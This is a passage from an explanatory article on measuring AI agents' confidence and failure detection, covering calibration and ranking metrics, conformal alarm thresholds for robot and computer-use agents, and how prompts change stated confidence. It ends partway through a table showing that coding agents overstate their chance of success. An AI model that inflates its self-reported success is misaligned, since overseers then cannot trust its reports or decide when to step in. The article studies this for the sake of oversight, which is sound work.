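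The ResNet-110 results also show why PR-N should be reported with the failure rate. With standard training, the network's PR-N was lower on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100 (43.7% against 66.5%), even though its AUROC was higher (90.8% against 85.0%). The network makes many more mistakes on CIFAR-100, so a selection of images from that dataset will usually contain more of them, which raises PR-N.

The ten episodes can reproduce this conflict, and other combinations of good and bad scores as well.

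| Forecast for the ten episodes | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| As stated: 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Recalibrated: 0.75, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Top two levels merged: 0.65, 0.65, 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 for every success, 0.9 for every failure | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Merging the top two levels halves the ECE because 0.65 is close to the merged group's success rate of 62.5%, but the agent's confidence no longer distinguishes its best group from its middling one. Telling a real agent to "be more cautious" could have the same effect. In the last row, by contrast, confidence predicts failure perfectly but is terribly calibrated. A user who learned to treat 0.9 as a failure could correct for this completely.

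### What a ranking score leaves out

AUROC doesn't account for the base rate, so it can rise when an agent gets worse. Suppose retraining makes the agent fail the two tasks it used to complete with confidence 0.7, and lowers its confidence in both to 0.5. It now completes three tasks instead of five. The remaining successes rank above failures in 19.5 of 21 pairs, counting ties as half. The AUROC therefore rises from 0.78 to 0.93 because the new failures are easy to spot, even though the agent used to complete those tasks.

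Jaeger and colleagues make this argument about classifiers, where adding a confidence method often changes the classifier's answers as well. In earlier published results, one such method, ConfidNet, had a better AUROC than a baseline that averages many runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this, but the baseline also made the classifier more accurate. It therefore did better on AURC, which accounts for accuracy and is better when lower, scoring 0.067 on CIFAR-100 compared with 0.073 for ConfidNet. In their wider benchmark, which included corrupted images and unfamiliar classes, none of the published methods consistently beat simple scores based on the highest class probability. They recommend AURC as the main measure. For the retrained agent, AURC rose from 0.31 to 0.42, correctly indicating worse performance.

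A second complaint is that AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose two agents each complete five of ten tasks. The first gives its highest confidence to a failure, the second gives its lowest confidence to a success, and both rank the other nine tasks perfectly. Each misorders five of the 25 success-failure pairs, for an AUROC of 0.80. A user who acts only on the four highest-ranked tasks gets three successes from the first agent and four from the second, while a supervisor who checks the four lowest-ranked tasks finds four failures with the first agent and three with the second.

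AURC is much better for the second agent, at 0.23 against 0.43 for the first. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this a defect of the metric. Risk at low coverage is calculated over few cases, so one very confident failure can dominate the whole area. In a comparison of two confidence methods on CIFAR-10, the method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking got the better AURC. The other method made 446 errors, and four highly confident ones did much to worsen its AURC. The most confident errors of both methods were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images.

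Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted failures by all attempts, including those the system declined. If *r* is the success rate,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *r*(1 − *r*) + ½(1 − *r*)²

The ten episodes have an AUGRC of 0.22 × 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.18. The two agents that each have one misplaced episode both score 0.175, and the retrained agent scores worse, at 0.26. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence methods on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of them. Neither measure suits every user. AURC's heavy penalty for confident failures may be appropriate where a single one would be a disaster, and a user who knows the intended coverage should look at the risk at that coverage instead of any average.

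The third objection is that AUROC ignores the size of errors in confidence. A success scored 0.51 and a failure scored 0.49 count as much as a success scored 0.99 and a failure scored 0.01. Jaeger and colleagues reply that a threshold can be set from past cases without calibrated scores, for example one that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. They tried this on CIFAR-100 with a maximum error rate of 15%. The limit held well on new images of the same kind but began to fail as they corrupted the images.

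That reply works for a stream of similar tasks, but it does little for someone with one unusual task and no record of the agent's past work. If the agent reports a confidence of 0.7, this user has nothing to rank it against and must take the number at face value, so calibration matters more. This is also why the two camps disagree about the Brier score. Traub and colleagues count its sensitivity to calibration as a flaw because it can hide an improvement in ranking, but that sensitivity is an advantage for a user with a single task.

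### From classifiers to agents

Researchers who study agents have mostly adopted both kinds of measure. Yu and colleagues report ECE, AUROC, PR-P and PR-N for their Minecraft agents, and the prompt that scores better on one measure does not always score better on another. When GPT-4V reviewed its own answer in a separate session, its ECE was 0.21 and its AUROC 0.76. When it listed several possible answers with a probability for each, its ECE was better, at 0.17, but its AUROC was worse, at 0.73. For STEVE, a model adapted to Minecraft, step-by-step reasoning and explicit planning both gave an ECE of 0.26, but their AUROCs were 0.72 and 0.67 respectively. With only thirty tasks, differences this small may be due to chance.

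The chance levels of PR-P and PR-N always add up to 1. When simply asked for its confidence, MineLLM, another Minecraft model, scored 0.51 on PR-P and 0.39 on PR-N, a total of 0.90. If both values come from the same set of episodes, at least one is below chance, even though the AUROC of 0.53 is slightly above chance.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar range of measures to GUI grounding, where each attempt is a single click. Kumar and colleagues score 27 confidence signals on four open-weight models and four datasets, using measures that include AUROC, AURC, ECE and the Brier score. Before computing ECE and the Brier score, they use a fifth of the clicks to fit a correction that never reverses the order of the scores, then test on the rest. Their calibration results therefore describe the error that remains after rescaling,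 which is the part this view considers important. They warn that error detection, selective execution and calibration may favour different signals.

In one of their results on a short task, Gemini 3.1 Pro hit the target in only 44.7% of attempts on the ScreenSpot-V2 dataset, but its stated confidence separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.966. A user could therefore allow only the high-confidence clicks. But because nearly all the confidence values were close to 0 or 1, the user would have little scope to accept slightly more risk in exchange for more coverage.

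Declining a click leaves the screen unchanged, but an agent that stops at step 400 of an expense claim has already used most of its budget and may leave a half-completed form behind. In the coverage figure, this is one declined task, the same as a claim the agent never started.

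## The case for judging confidence by the interventions it allows

Suppose the agent misreads a receipt at step 102 of the expense claim and types the wrong amount. If an alarm goes off at step 110, a person can correct one figure. At step 480 they would have to check the whole form, and after step 492 the agent has already submitted the claim. An AUROC based on each run's highest failure score would be the same in all three cases, because it doesn't depend on when the score rose.

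False alarms also affect whether anyone can use a warning. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts a day and 90 succeed. An alarm that catches nine of the ten failures but also goes off in a third of the successful attempts would give the operator 30 false alarms a day along with the nine real ones, and many operators would stop responding.

On this view, a confidence signal is good if an operator can set an alarm on it in advance and get enough warning to act, with few false alarms. A good average score doesn't guarantee early warning or few false alarms. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared five failure scores for a simulated robot arm. On one set of tasks with altered objects, one score had an AUROC of 0.848, but the alarm based on it had a balanced accuracy of only 0.537. Balanced accuracy is the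 average of the share of failures that set off the alarm and the share of successes that don't, so an alarm that always goes off or never goes off scores 0.5.

Most tests of such alarms use robots whose VLAs output movements instead of words, so researchers compute a failure score from the model's internal activity or planned movements rather than use stated confidence. The same tests would work for stated confidence, with one minus the confidence as the failure score, but results for computed scores don't show how well stated confidence would predict failure.

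### Setting an alarm from successful runs

A conformal threshold is an alarm level that limits how often false alarms occur. Setting one requires only successful runs. Suppose an operator has 19 of them, none used to build the failure score. For each run, the operator records the highest failure score at any step, because a single alarm interrupts a run. The operator then sets the threshold to the highest of those 19 values, and the alarm goes off whenever a new run's score exceeds it.

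If the next run also succeeds, there are 20 successful runs, each with its own highest value. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, each is equally likely to have the largest of these values. The new run therefore has at most a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of setting off the alarm. This bound holds however the scores are distributed.

For *N* successful runs and a false-alarm limit *α*, the operator sorts the *N* values from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

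*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 runs and a 5% limit, *k* is 19, the highest value. With the 50 runs that Lee and Har used for each group of simulated tasks, *k* is 49, the second highest. Ten runs are too few for a 5% limit, since *k* would be 11. The highest of ten values gives a limit of 1/11, or about 9%.

The 5% limit also holds only on average over the sets of 19 runs the operator might have collected. An unlucky set makes the threshold too low, and the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% is 0.9<sup>19</sup>, or about one in seven.

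The guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the alarm misses. If the failure score were a single random number for each run, the guarantee would still hold, but the alarm would catch only about 5% of failures. Stated confidence could have the same problem. Suppose an agent's confidence briefly fell to 40% in one of the 19 successful runs. The alarm would then go off only below 40%, and an agent that stated 80% throughout a failed run would never trigger it.

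The guarantee can also fail when conditions change, because the new runs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. New lighting might raise the failure score in every run, including the successful ones. Lee and Har set their thresholds on the original tasks and reused them on the altered ones, which their guarantee does not cover. This may partly explain why a score that ranked runs well produced such a poor alarm.

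Some detectors use a threshold that changes during the run. Failure scores often rise even in successful runs, so a threshold that suits the end of a run may be too high to detect failures near the start. At step *t*, the threshold is *μ<sub>t</sub>* + *b<sub>t</sub>*, where *μ<sub>t</sub>* is the average score of successful runs at that step and *b<sub>t</sub>* is a margin. For the guarantee to hold, the margin must be wide enough that a successful run's score stays below the threshold at every step with the chosen probability.

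Setting a separate 5% false-alarm limit at each step does not guarantee that at most 5% of successful runs will set off an alarm. With 20 independent checks, 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%, of successful runs would set off at least one. Scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still exceed 5%.

### A failure detector for many robot tasks

*SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector for VLAs that learns from some tasks and must then work on others. Each time the VLA chooses its next movements, the detector takes the activations from the model's final layer, just before they are converted into actions. It condenses them into one vector and feeds it to a small neural network with one or two layers, which takes less than a millisecond.

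The detector comes in two versions. The first gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total. The second uses an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, and its score stays between 0 and 1. Training raises the score at every step of failed runs and lowers it at every step of successful ones. Training therefore needs labelled failures, as does the temporal-difference calibration of Francis-Meretzki and colleagues (2026). The alarm threshold varies over time and is set from successful runs on the training tasks.

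The simulated tests cover three VLAs on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long manipulation tasks, and a version of one of those VLAs on SimplerEnv, which simulates two real robots. Three of the LIBERO-10 tasks were unseen, and those three varied between repetitions. The table gives the AUROC of the running-total version, and the best result from any rival method on the unseen tasks.

| Model and simulator | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Best rival, unseen tasks |
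|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.695 |
| π<sub>0</sub>-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.853 |
| π<sub>0</sub>, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.752 |
| π<sub>0</sub>, SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.747 |

The best competing method differs from row to row. Averaged over all four tests, the detector scored 0.780 on unseen tasks, and the best single competing method scored 0.739. Methods based on token probabilities did much worse, averaging between 0.54 and 0.62 for the two models that produce tokens. The best competing methods for π<sub>0</sub>-FAST and π<sub>0</sub> on LIBERO-10 sample ten possible actions at every step, which slows the robot down. But a simpler method, which needs only one action and compares the model's internal state with those from past successes and failures, also beat the running-total version on the unseen tasks in both tests.

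On a real robot arm, the results were much weaker. The test had 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. No method had an AUROC above 0.64 on the unseen tasks, about halfway between chance and the average in simulation. *SAFE* suggests that failures in these tasks were too varied to share a pattern in the model's internal activity.

The false-alarm limit also didn't hold reliably on unseen tasks. Across five tests, four simulated and one real, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen limit in two and exceeded it in three. None of the rival methods kept to the limit consistently either. This is a serious weakness in a robot meant for new tasks, because its operator can't rely on the limit when a warning is most useful.

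### Why early alarms can be misleading

Detection time is the share of a run that has passed when the alarm first goes off. An alarm that goes off at the first step of every run has a perfect detection time of zero, but it is useless because it doesn't distinguish runs that will fail from runs that will succeed.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) shows how large this effect can be. Its detector, FIPER, monitors robot controllers that each perform a single task from camera images. FIPER learns only from successful runs and combines two scores. One measures how unfamiliar the robot's view is, using a network trained on familiar views to copy the outputs of a fixed random network, which it does less accurately on unfamiliar views.

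The other score measures the controller's uncertainty. FIPER samples many possible plans and calculates their entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few tight groups. Measuring only the distance between plans would be misleading, because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may produce two very different plans that both work.

FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores, each summed over the last few steps, exceed their thresholds. So if each threshold on its own limits false alarms to 5%, the combined alarm's false-alarm rate is also at most 5%. If either score alone could trigger the alarm, the rate could be as high as 10%.

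The table compares four versions of the alarm, averaged over three simulated and two real tasks.

| Alarm goes off when | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Band for the whole run | 72% | 16% | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Both scores are high | Separate limit at each step | 91% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 0.68 | 0.20 |
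| Either score is high | Separate limit at each step | 100% | 95% | 0.53 | 0.02 |

The last alarm has by far the best detection time because it goes off almost immediately in nearly every run. The first two have the same balanced accuracy but would create very different workloads for an operator. In 100 attempts with ten failures, the first would catch about seven failures and raise 14 false alarms, while the second would catch nine but raise about 32 false alarms.

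Römer and colleagues use the second version for their main comparison, in which FIPER has a balanced accuracy of 0.78, against 0.69 for the best of four earlier methods. They chose each method's threshold type using a measure that rewards early detection. FIPER's best overall result therefore comes from a threshold that its false-alarm guarantee does not cover.

The first version has the guarantee in principle, but its false-alarm rate of 16% still exceeds the experiment's limits of 1% to 10%. Many of the test runs had altered objects or starting positions, which the guarantee does not cover. The experiment also used the same successful runs to train the unfamiliarity score and to set the threshold, although the proof requires separate sets. There were only ten such runs for the real tasks.

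Lee and Har tested FIPER's two scores separately on a VLA, along with a new score of their own. To compute the new score, they add small random changes to the weights of four copies of the model, then measure how much the copies and the original disagree about the next movements. For a test on a real robot, they trained the model and set the alarm with a green cup, then had the robot pick up a black cup and put it in a box. The robot succeeded in 30 runs and failed in 20.

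| Failure score | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar internal state (random network) | 0.948 | 0.908 | 0.60 |
| Disagreement between altered copies | 0.862 | 0.825 | 0.51 |
| Distance from groups of familiar states | 0.822 | 0.733 | 0.51 |
| Spread of sampled actions | 0.803 | 0.800 | 0.48 |
| Entropy of sampled actions | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.33 |

The scores that separate failures from successes best also give the latest warnings. An operator who needs to stop the arm before it drops something might reasonably prefer a score lower in the table that warns earlier, if they can tolerate its errors. With only 20 failures, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

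The order changed in a larger simulated test of 6,000 runs, where the altered copies had the best average AUROC (0.866) and balanced accuracy (0.760). The spread of sampled actions gave earlier warnings, with an average detection time of 0.49 compared with 0.56. But the two detection times are averaged over different sets of tasks, because Lee and Har left out any set where an alarm caught fewer than 40% of failures or went off in more than 60% of successes.

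Researchers also differ in how they treat missed failures when they average detection times. Suppose a detector catches four of ten failures, each 20% of the way through the run. Römer and colleagues, like Lee and Har, count only the failures it catches, so its average detection time would be 0.20. *SAFE* gives each missed failure a detection time of 1, which would make the average (4 × 0.20 + 6 × 1) / 10 = 0.68.

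Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, also give missed failures a detection time of 1. They calculate detection time and precision, the share of alarms that are real, at every possible threshold and measure the area under the resulting curve. The area is between 0 and 1, and lower is better. An alarm that always goes off at the first step can't score well, because its precision is poor.

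Their own detector raises an alarm if the model's internal state is unlike its training data or if its successive plans contradict each other. They compared it with STAC, an older method that samples 32 plans at each step and measures how well they agree with the previous ones. When the X-VLA model was tested on LIBERO-Plus, a large set of altered simulated tasks, STAC separated failures from successes almost perfectly. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 1.00, compared with 0.94 for the new detector. But the new detector did much better on a score that combines precision and detection time, where lower is better, with 0.18 to STAC's 0.31. Ranking the two by precision and recall alone would have favoured STAC, even though it detects failures later.

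The result depends on the model. With π<sub>0.5</sub>, another VLA, the new detector's combined score was 0.47, slightly worse than the 0.43 of FIPER's entropy score. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector has no formal guarantee and can miss a robot that stops too soon or doesn't follow its instructions. In such cases, the robot's internal state and plans may both look normal.

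### When the failure began

To judge whether an alarm is early or late, researchers need to know when the failure began as well as when the alarm went off. An alarm halfway through a run is early if the robot drops the cup near the end, but late if the robot picked up the wrong cup at the start.

For *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) watched simulated robot runs frame by frame and marked the point where the robot first clearly went wrong, such as by missing an object or getting stuck. If the robot recovered and finished the task, they also marked the point of recovery. These labels allow separate tests of whether a run will end in failure and whether the robot is in trouble at a given moment.

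Their detector uses the same kind of internal information as *SAFE*, but first learns from signs of trouble in the robot's planned movements, such as freezing or wild swings. The researchers then label a small number of runs that the detector finds hard to judge. This avoids treating the normal start of a failed run as part of the failure. On unseen tasks with π<sub>0</sub>, one version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.905 for individual moments and 0.818 for whole runs. The corresponding version of the *SAFE* detector had 0.766 and 0.677.

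With OpenVLA, however, neither detector reliably predicted which runs would fail. On unseen tasks, the two versions of FailureSpot had whole-run AUROCs of 0.503 and 0.561, and the two versions of the *SAFE* detector had 0.545 and 0.572. The 0.545 is far below the 0.735 originally reported for the same version and model. Ma and colleagues trained on three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks and tested on the other seven, whereas the original experiment trained on seven and tested on three, so the *SAFE* detector may need many more training tasks to work well on new ones.

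The runs in which the robot recovered also show a problem with counting false alarms. If the robot misses the cup, triggers the alarm, then tries again and succeeds, a whole-run test counts a false alarm even though the robot was in trouble when the alarm went off. Whether the operator should have stepped in depends on how likely the robot was to recover without help.

Deciding when a failure started takes some judgement. Seligmann and colleagues don't mark a starting point because their robots may retry a failed step, which makes any single point arbitrary. When a start is marked, an alarm long before it isn't necessarily a good prediction, because it may have been a false alarm in a run that later failed for another reason.

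### Limiting missed failures as well

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) require the false-alarm rate to be at most *α* and the share of failures caught by the time the failure begins to be at least *β*. An alarm after that point counts as a miss.

Their method tests a range of thresholds on successful and failed runs and keeps those for which the data support both limits with a chosen level of certainty. It then selects the one that catches the most failures in time. If no threshold passes, the operator learns that the detector can't meet both limits, which is more useful than a threshold that controls only false alarms.

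The extra assurance requires more data. An operator who chooses a single threshold in advance needs 29 failed runs, all caught in time, to be 95% sure that at least 90% of failures set off a timely alarm (0.9<sup>29</sup> is just below 0.05). The operator needs 59 successful runs, all without an alarm, to be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The 19 runs in the earlier example are enough only for a limit that holds on average.

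Podolinsky and colleagues collected 3,180 runs, with the start of each failure marked. Whenever their method found a suitable threshold, both limits held on new runs of familiar tasks. For the other detectors they tested, both limits held in 57% to 71% of cases. On unseen tasks, the new method's false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of cases, which is clearly better than the 0% to 21% for the others but less than half at the lower end.

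Failed runs are expensive to collect and can damage a robot or injure someone, so Römer and colleagues, Lee and Har, and Seligmann and colleagues designed detectors that don't need them. Without failed runs, though, an operator can't put a limit on how many failures a detector will miss.

### Deciding which clicks to accept

A computer agent can use a similar method before each click. For GUI grounding, *SafeGround* (2026) samples several clicks for the same instruction and measures how widely they spread across the screen. The agent goes ahead if the clicks cluster tightly, and can stop or ask for help if they are scattered. The threshold for spread comes from a calibration set of screenshots with known targets. *SafeGround* applies the method to ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of screenshots from professional software.

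The threshold limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted clicks that miss their target. This rate is the same as the risk in selective execution. Unlike the false-alarm rate, it does not measure how many correct clicks the agent declines.

Suppose a user wants at most 10% of accepted clicks to be wrong and uses a calibration set to test possible confidence thresholds. A strict threshold accepts 100 calibration clicks, of which four are wrong. A standard calculation gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 9%, so this threshold passes. A looser threshold accepts 150 clicks, of which 12 are wrong. Its observed error rate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%, so the user should reject it.

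This kind of limit suits someone who wants to know how far to trust the agent's clicks, but the limit still depends on new screenshots resembling the calibration set. Conformal methods can also mark a region likely to contain the target, as in the ARGUS benchmark.

### Would help change the result?

An early, reliable alarm is still of little use if nobody can do anything about the failure. The intervention advantage is the difference that help would make to the chance of success:

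*Δ<sub>t</sub>* = Pr(success | *H<sub>t</sub>*, help now) − Pr(success | *H<sub>t</sub>*, carry on)

Here *H<sub>t</sub>* is everything that has happened up to step *t*. If a failure costs $100 and help costs $15, asking for help is worthwhile when the advantage exceeds 0.15. The earlier rule, to ask whenever the chance of success is below 0.85, assumed that help always prevents failure.

Four invented expense claims show how much this assumption matters.

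| State of the claim | Success without help | Success with help | Advantage | Net value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has mixed up two receipts | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | $45 |
| A hotel may not send a receipt in time | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | −$10 |
| The agent is unsure which daily rate applies | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | $20 |
| The agent is correcting its own mistake | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 | −$20 |

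The first two claims are equally likely to fail, but help makes a large difference only to the first. If a supervisor has time to help with two claims and chooses those most likely to fail, the expected number of successes rises by 0.65. Choosing the first and third instead would raise it by 0.95. Interrupting the agent on the last claim does slight harm because the agent loses its place.

Even perfect calibration and failure prediction would not solve this problem, because both concern what happens if the agent carries on. This is the strongest argument for judging confidence by the interventions it allows. Calibration is still needed, because the advantage of help is the difference between the probabilities of success with and without it. An agent that overstates its chance of success without help will make help look less valuable than it is.

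The advantage is difficult to measure because each run has only one outcome. If a person helps and the claim succeeds, nobody knows whether it would have succeeded anyway. A simulator can return to the same point and try both options, but this is usually impossible in a real kitchen or a live email account. Even in a simulator, results vary by chance. If the true success rates were 30% without help and 50% with it, 20 attempts at each would estimate the difference with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the 20-point advantage could easily go undetected.

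Records of past interventions can also be misleading, because people tend to step in when a run is going badly. Runs with help may therefore fail more often than runs without it, even if the help is useful. A fairer test would be to decide at random whether to help each time the alarm goes off. This would take about 90 alarms with help and 90 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 50%.

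The result would also apply only to one kind of help at one point in the run. A second attempt, an extra check and a human expert could each have different advantages. An operator who lets the agent continue can still ask for help later, so it may be better to wait for more evidence, as long as any mistake can still be reversed.

Most tests of failure detectors for robots don't examine what happens after the alarm. Seligmann and colleagues and Ma and colleagues leave recovery to future work. Podolinsky and colleagues predict the type of failure, such as a bad grasp, and when the alarm goes off, they change the model's internal activity to steer the robot's behaviour. They report that this can improve success on a real robot. To find out how much of the gain is due to the alarm, researchers would have to compare alarm-triggered steering with the same steering applied at random times or throughout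 the run.

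## How the question, its timing and the tools used change stated confidence

An agent that states 90% confidence in an expense claim with a missing attachment may be unable to detect the problem, or it might have found it if the user had told it to look for mistakes.

Researchers disagree about what a poor score for calibration or failure prediction shows. The agent may lack self-knowledge, in which case only more training or a better model will help, or the researchers may have asked badly, in which case a new prompt could fix the problem with little effort. The evidence is hard to interpret because a new prompt often also changes what the agent does. It can make the agent gather more information before it answers, or do the task differently and so change the outcome.

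### Thirty tasks in Minecraft

Yu and colleagues compare different questions put to multimodal agents in Minecraft. Ten of the thirty tasks are easy, such as finding a pig or crafting a stick. The ten medium tasks combine two or three pieces of information or several steps, such as finding a cow in the desert or smelting iron. The ten hard tasks involve up to six pieces of information or a long chain of steps. To obtain a diamond, for example, the agent has to collect wood, stone and iron, make better tools, and then search underground caves. An episode can last up to 6,000 steps.

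Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4V, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and two models adapted to Minecraft. MineLLM was trained on 500,000 pairs of game images and text, and STEVE builds on Meta's LLaMA-2. The researchers tested perception and planning separately, using five ways of asking for confidence. With the plain prompt, the model gave an answer and its confidence in it. In the separate review, it rated its confidence in a new session. With two other prompts, it either analysed the situation step by step or wrote a plan before rating its confidence. With the last, it gave several possible answers and a probability for each.

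The researchers also tried three ways of gathering more evidence. The agent could sample several possible actions, look at the scene again with a different focus, or consider what-if questions, such as what it would do if the object ahead were not an obstacle. They checked perception against the game's internal data and judged planning by whether the task succeeded.

| Way of asking | GPT-4V ECE | GPT-4V AUROC | MineLLM ECE | MineLLM AUROC | STEVE ECE | STEVE AUROC |
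|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Separate review | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Step by step | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Plan first | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Several answers | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Plain, with all three kinds of extra evidence | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

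The plain prompt did worst in all three models, which supports the view that a poor prompt can lower a model's score. But better prompts raised MineLLM's AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.64. Yu and colleagues suspect that training on Minecraft weakened the language skills of MineLLM and STEVE, including their ability to express uncertainty in words.

The last row makes it less certain that wording explains the differences. With extra evidence and the plain question, GPT-4V did about as well as it did with the best prompts. The step-by-step and plan-first prompts also make the model do more analysis before it gives a number, so they may have helped for the same reason. But extra thinking didn't always help, since what-if questions made STEVE's calibration worse under every way of asking.

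Yu and colleagues also compared confidence in perception with confidence in reasoning. Perception had the higher AUROC (0.79 against 0.71) and the lower ECE (0.22 against 0.26), and they conclude that reasoning involves more uncertainty. However, the game's data can show immediately whether the agent has recognised a pig, while the label for a plan depends on everything that happens later in the episode. A model could assess both equally well at the time and still score worse on its confidence in plans.

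### Checking the Minecraft results

Each final score is an average of step confidences over five episodes, so one step with very low confidence hardly affects it. The paper doesn't report how many scores each result is based on, how many bins the ECE uses, or any confidence intervals. If there were 150 episodes in ten equal bins, chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated agent an ECE of up to about 0.10.

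Some of the numbers also don't match. The comparison of perception and reasoning uses the plain prompt without extra evidence, and reports an ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.76 for all step scores combined. The main results for the plain prompt are an ECE of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.69 for GPT-4V, and worse for the other two models.

A similar problem affects a test of how many times to repeat the evidence gathering. With zero repetitions there is no extra evidence, so all three methods should start from the same ECE. Instead, ECE starts at 0.18 for sampling actions, 0.25 for looking again and 0.23 for what-if questions, and falls to 0.14, 0.18 and 0.17 after 15 repetitions. The starting values differ by up to 0.07, as much as the largest improvement.

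Unreported differences in the set-up could explain this. If the starting values instead come from repeated runs of the same set-up, ECE can vary by 0.07 or more between runs, and much of the main table could be noise. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because if the five prompts were equally good, the plain one would have the worst ECE in all three models only once in 125 times.

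An additional experiment with GPT-4V raised the limit to 12,000 steps. Fourteen of the fifteen reported success rates are even percentages, as expected with 50 episodes per difficulty level, but the other is 17%, which is impossible with 50 episodes.

| Way of asking | Easy: ECE, success | Medium: ECE, success | Hard: ECE, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.26, 84% | 0.35, 52% | 0.33, 17% |
| Separate review | 0.26, 92% | 0.35, 44% | 0.35, 12% |
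| Step by step | 0.11, 94% | 0.22, 54% | 0.31, 18% |
| Plan first | 0.12, 82% | 0.22, 48% | 0.32, 18% |
| Several answers | 0.32, 74% | 0.40, 32% | 0.41, 8% |

Here, only the step-by-step and plan-first prompts beat the plain one. Asking for several answers gave the worst calibration at every level, even though it had cut the ECE from 0.27 to 0.17 in the main experiment. Both results can be correct, because overconfidence on hard tasks can cancel underconfidence on easy ones when the tasks share bins. There was some underconfidence on easy tasks, since the separate review had an ECE of 0.26 on them. With a success rate of 92%, overconfidence alone could not produce an ECE above 0.08.

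On medium tasks, GPT-4V succeeded 52% of the time with the plain prompt but 32% when it had to give several answers. That difference is about twice its standard error, so the prompt probably changed how well the agent played as well as how it rated itself. If so, comparing ECE between the two prompts means comparing confidence in two different sets of attempts.

All three models are several generations old, and newer ones may respond differently to the same prompts. In April 2026, Yu and colleagues' project page still cited only the original March 2025 preprint and listed no replication.

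### Changing only the words

This problem also occurs outside Minecraft. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), a study of language models answering questions, points out that experiments that change the prompt usually change the answer too. It is easier to keep the answer fixed and reword only the question about confidence in text-only question answering.

The effect of changing the confidence question depends on how different the versions are. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested seven versions, which changed the scale, asked for "certainty" instead of "probability", or asked for words instead of numbers. On its stability measure, where higher is better, stated confidence scored 0.913 across these versions, compared with 0.986 when only the wording of the original task changed.

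Simple paraphrases have less effect. *I-CALM* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini four prompts with the same meaning, and the confidence intervals for their Brier scores overlapped. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) searched a small text-only model for the components that inflate its stated confidence. When the researchers reworded the confidence question in three ways, six to eight of the top ten components stayed the same, so the model's overconfidence was not just a reaction to one phrase.

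Text-only agents show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues asked a search agent for its confidence alongside each tool call, in its written reasoning before the call, or in a separate model call after each step. All three methods predicted failure poorly early in the episode and much better at the end. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* also reports overconfidence with all three of its prompting methods. Given these results, a small change of wording is unlikely to fix a badly calibrated agent, but a question that makes the agent look for different evidence might help.

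Where wording does affect confidence, researchers can combine several versions of a prompt instead of choosing one. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* proposes such prompt ensembles for VLAs, though these models don't state their confidence in words.

### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how the timing of the question affects stated confidence in text-only coding agents. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. One agent did the work, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success.

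Before the work begins, the second agent can read the code but can't change or run it. During the work, it sees the record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviews the finished change. Another version of the review prompt tells it to find bugs before it gives an estimate. The table shows the average estimates.

| Model | Actual success | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | After, looking for bugs |
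|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
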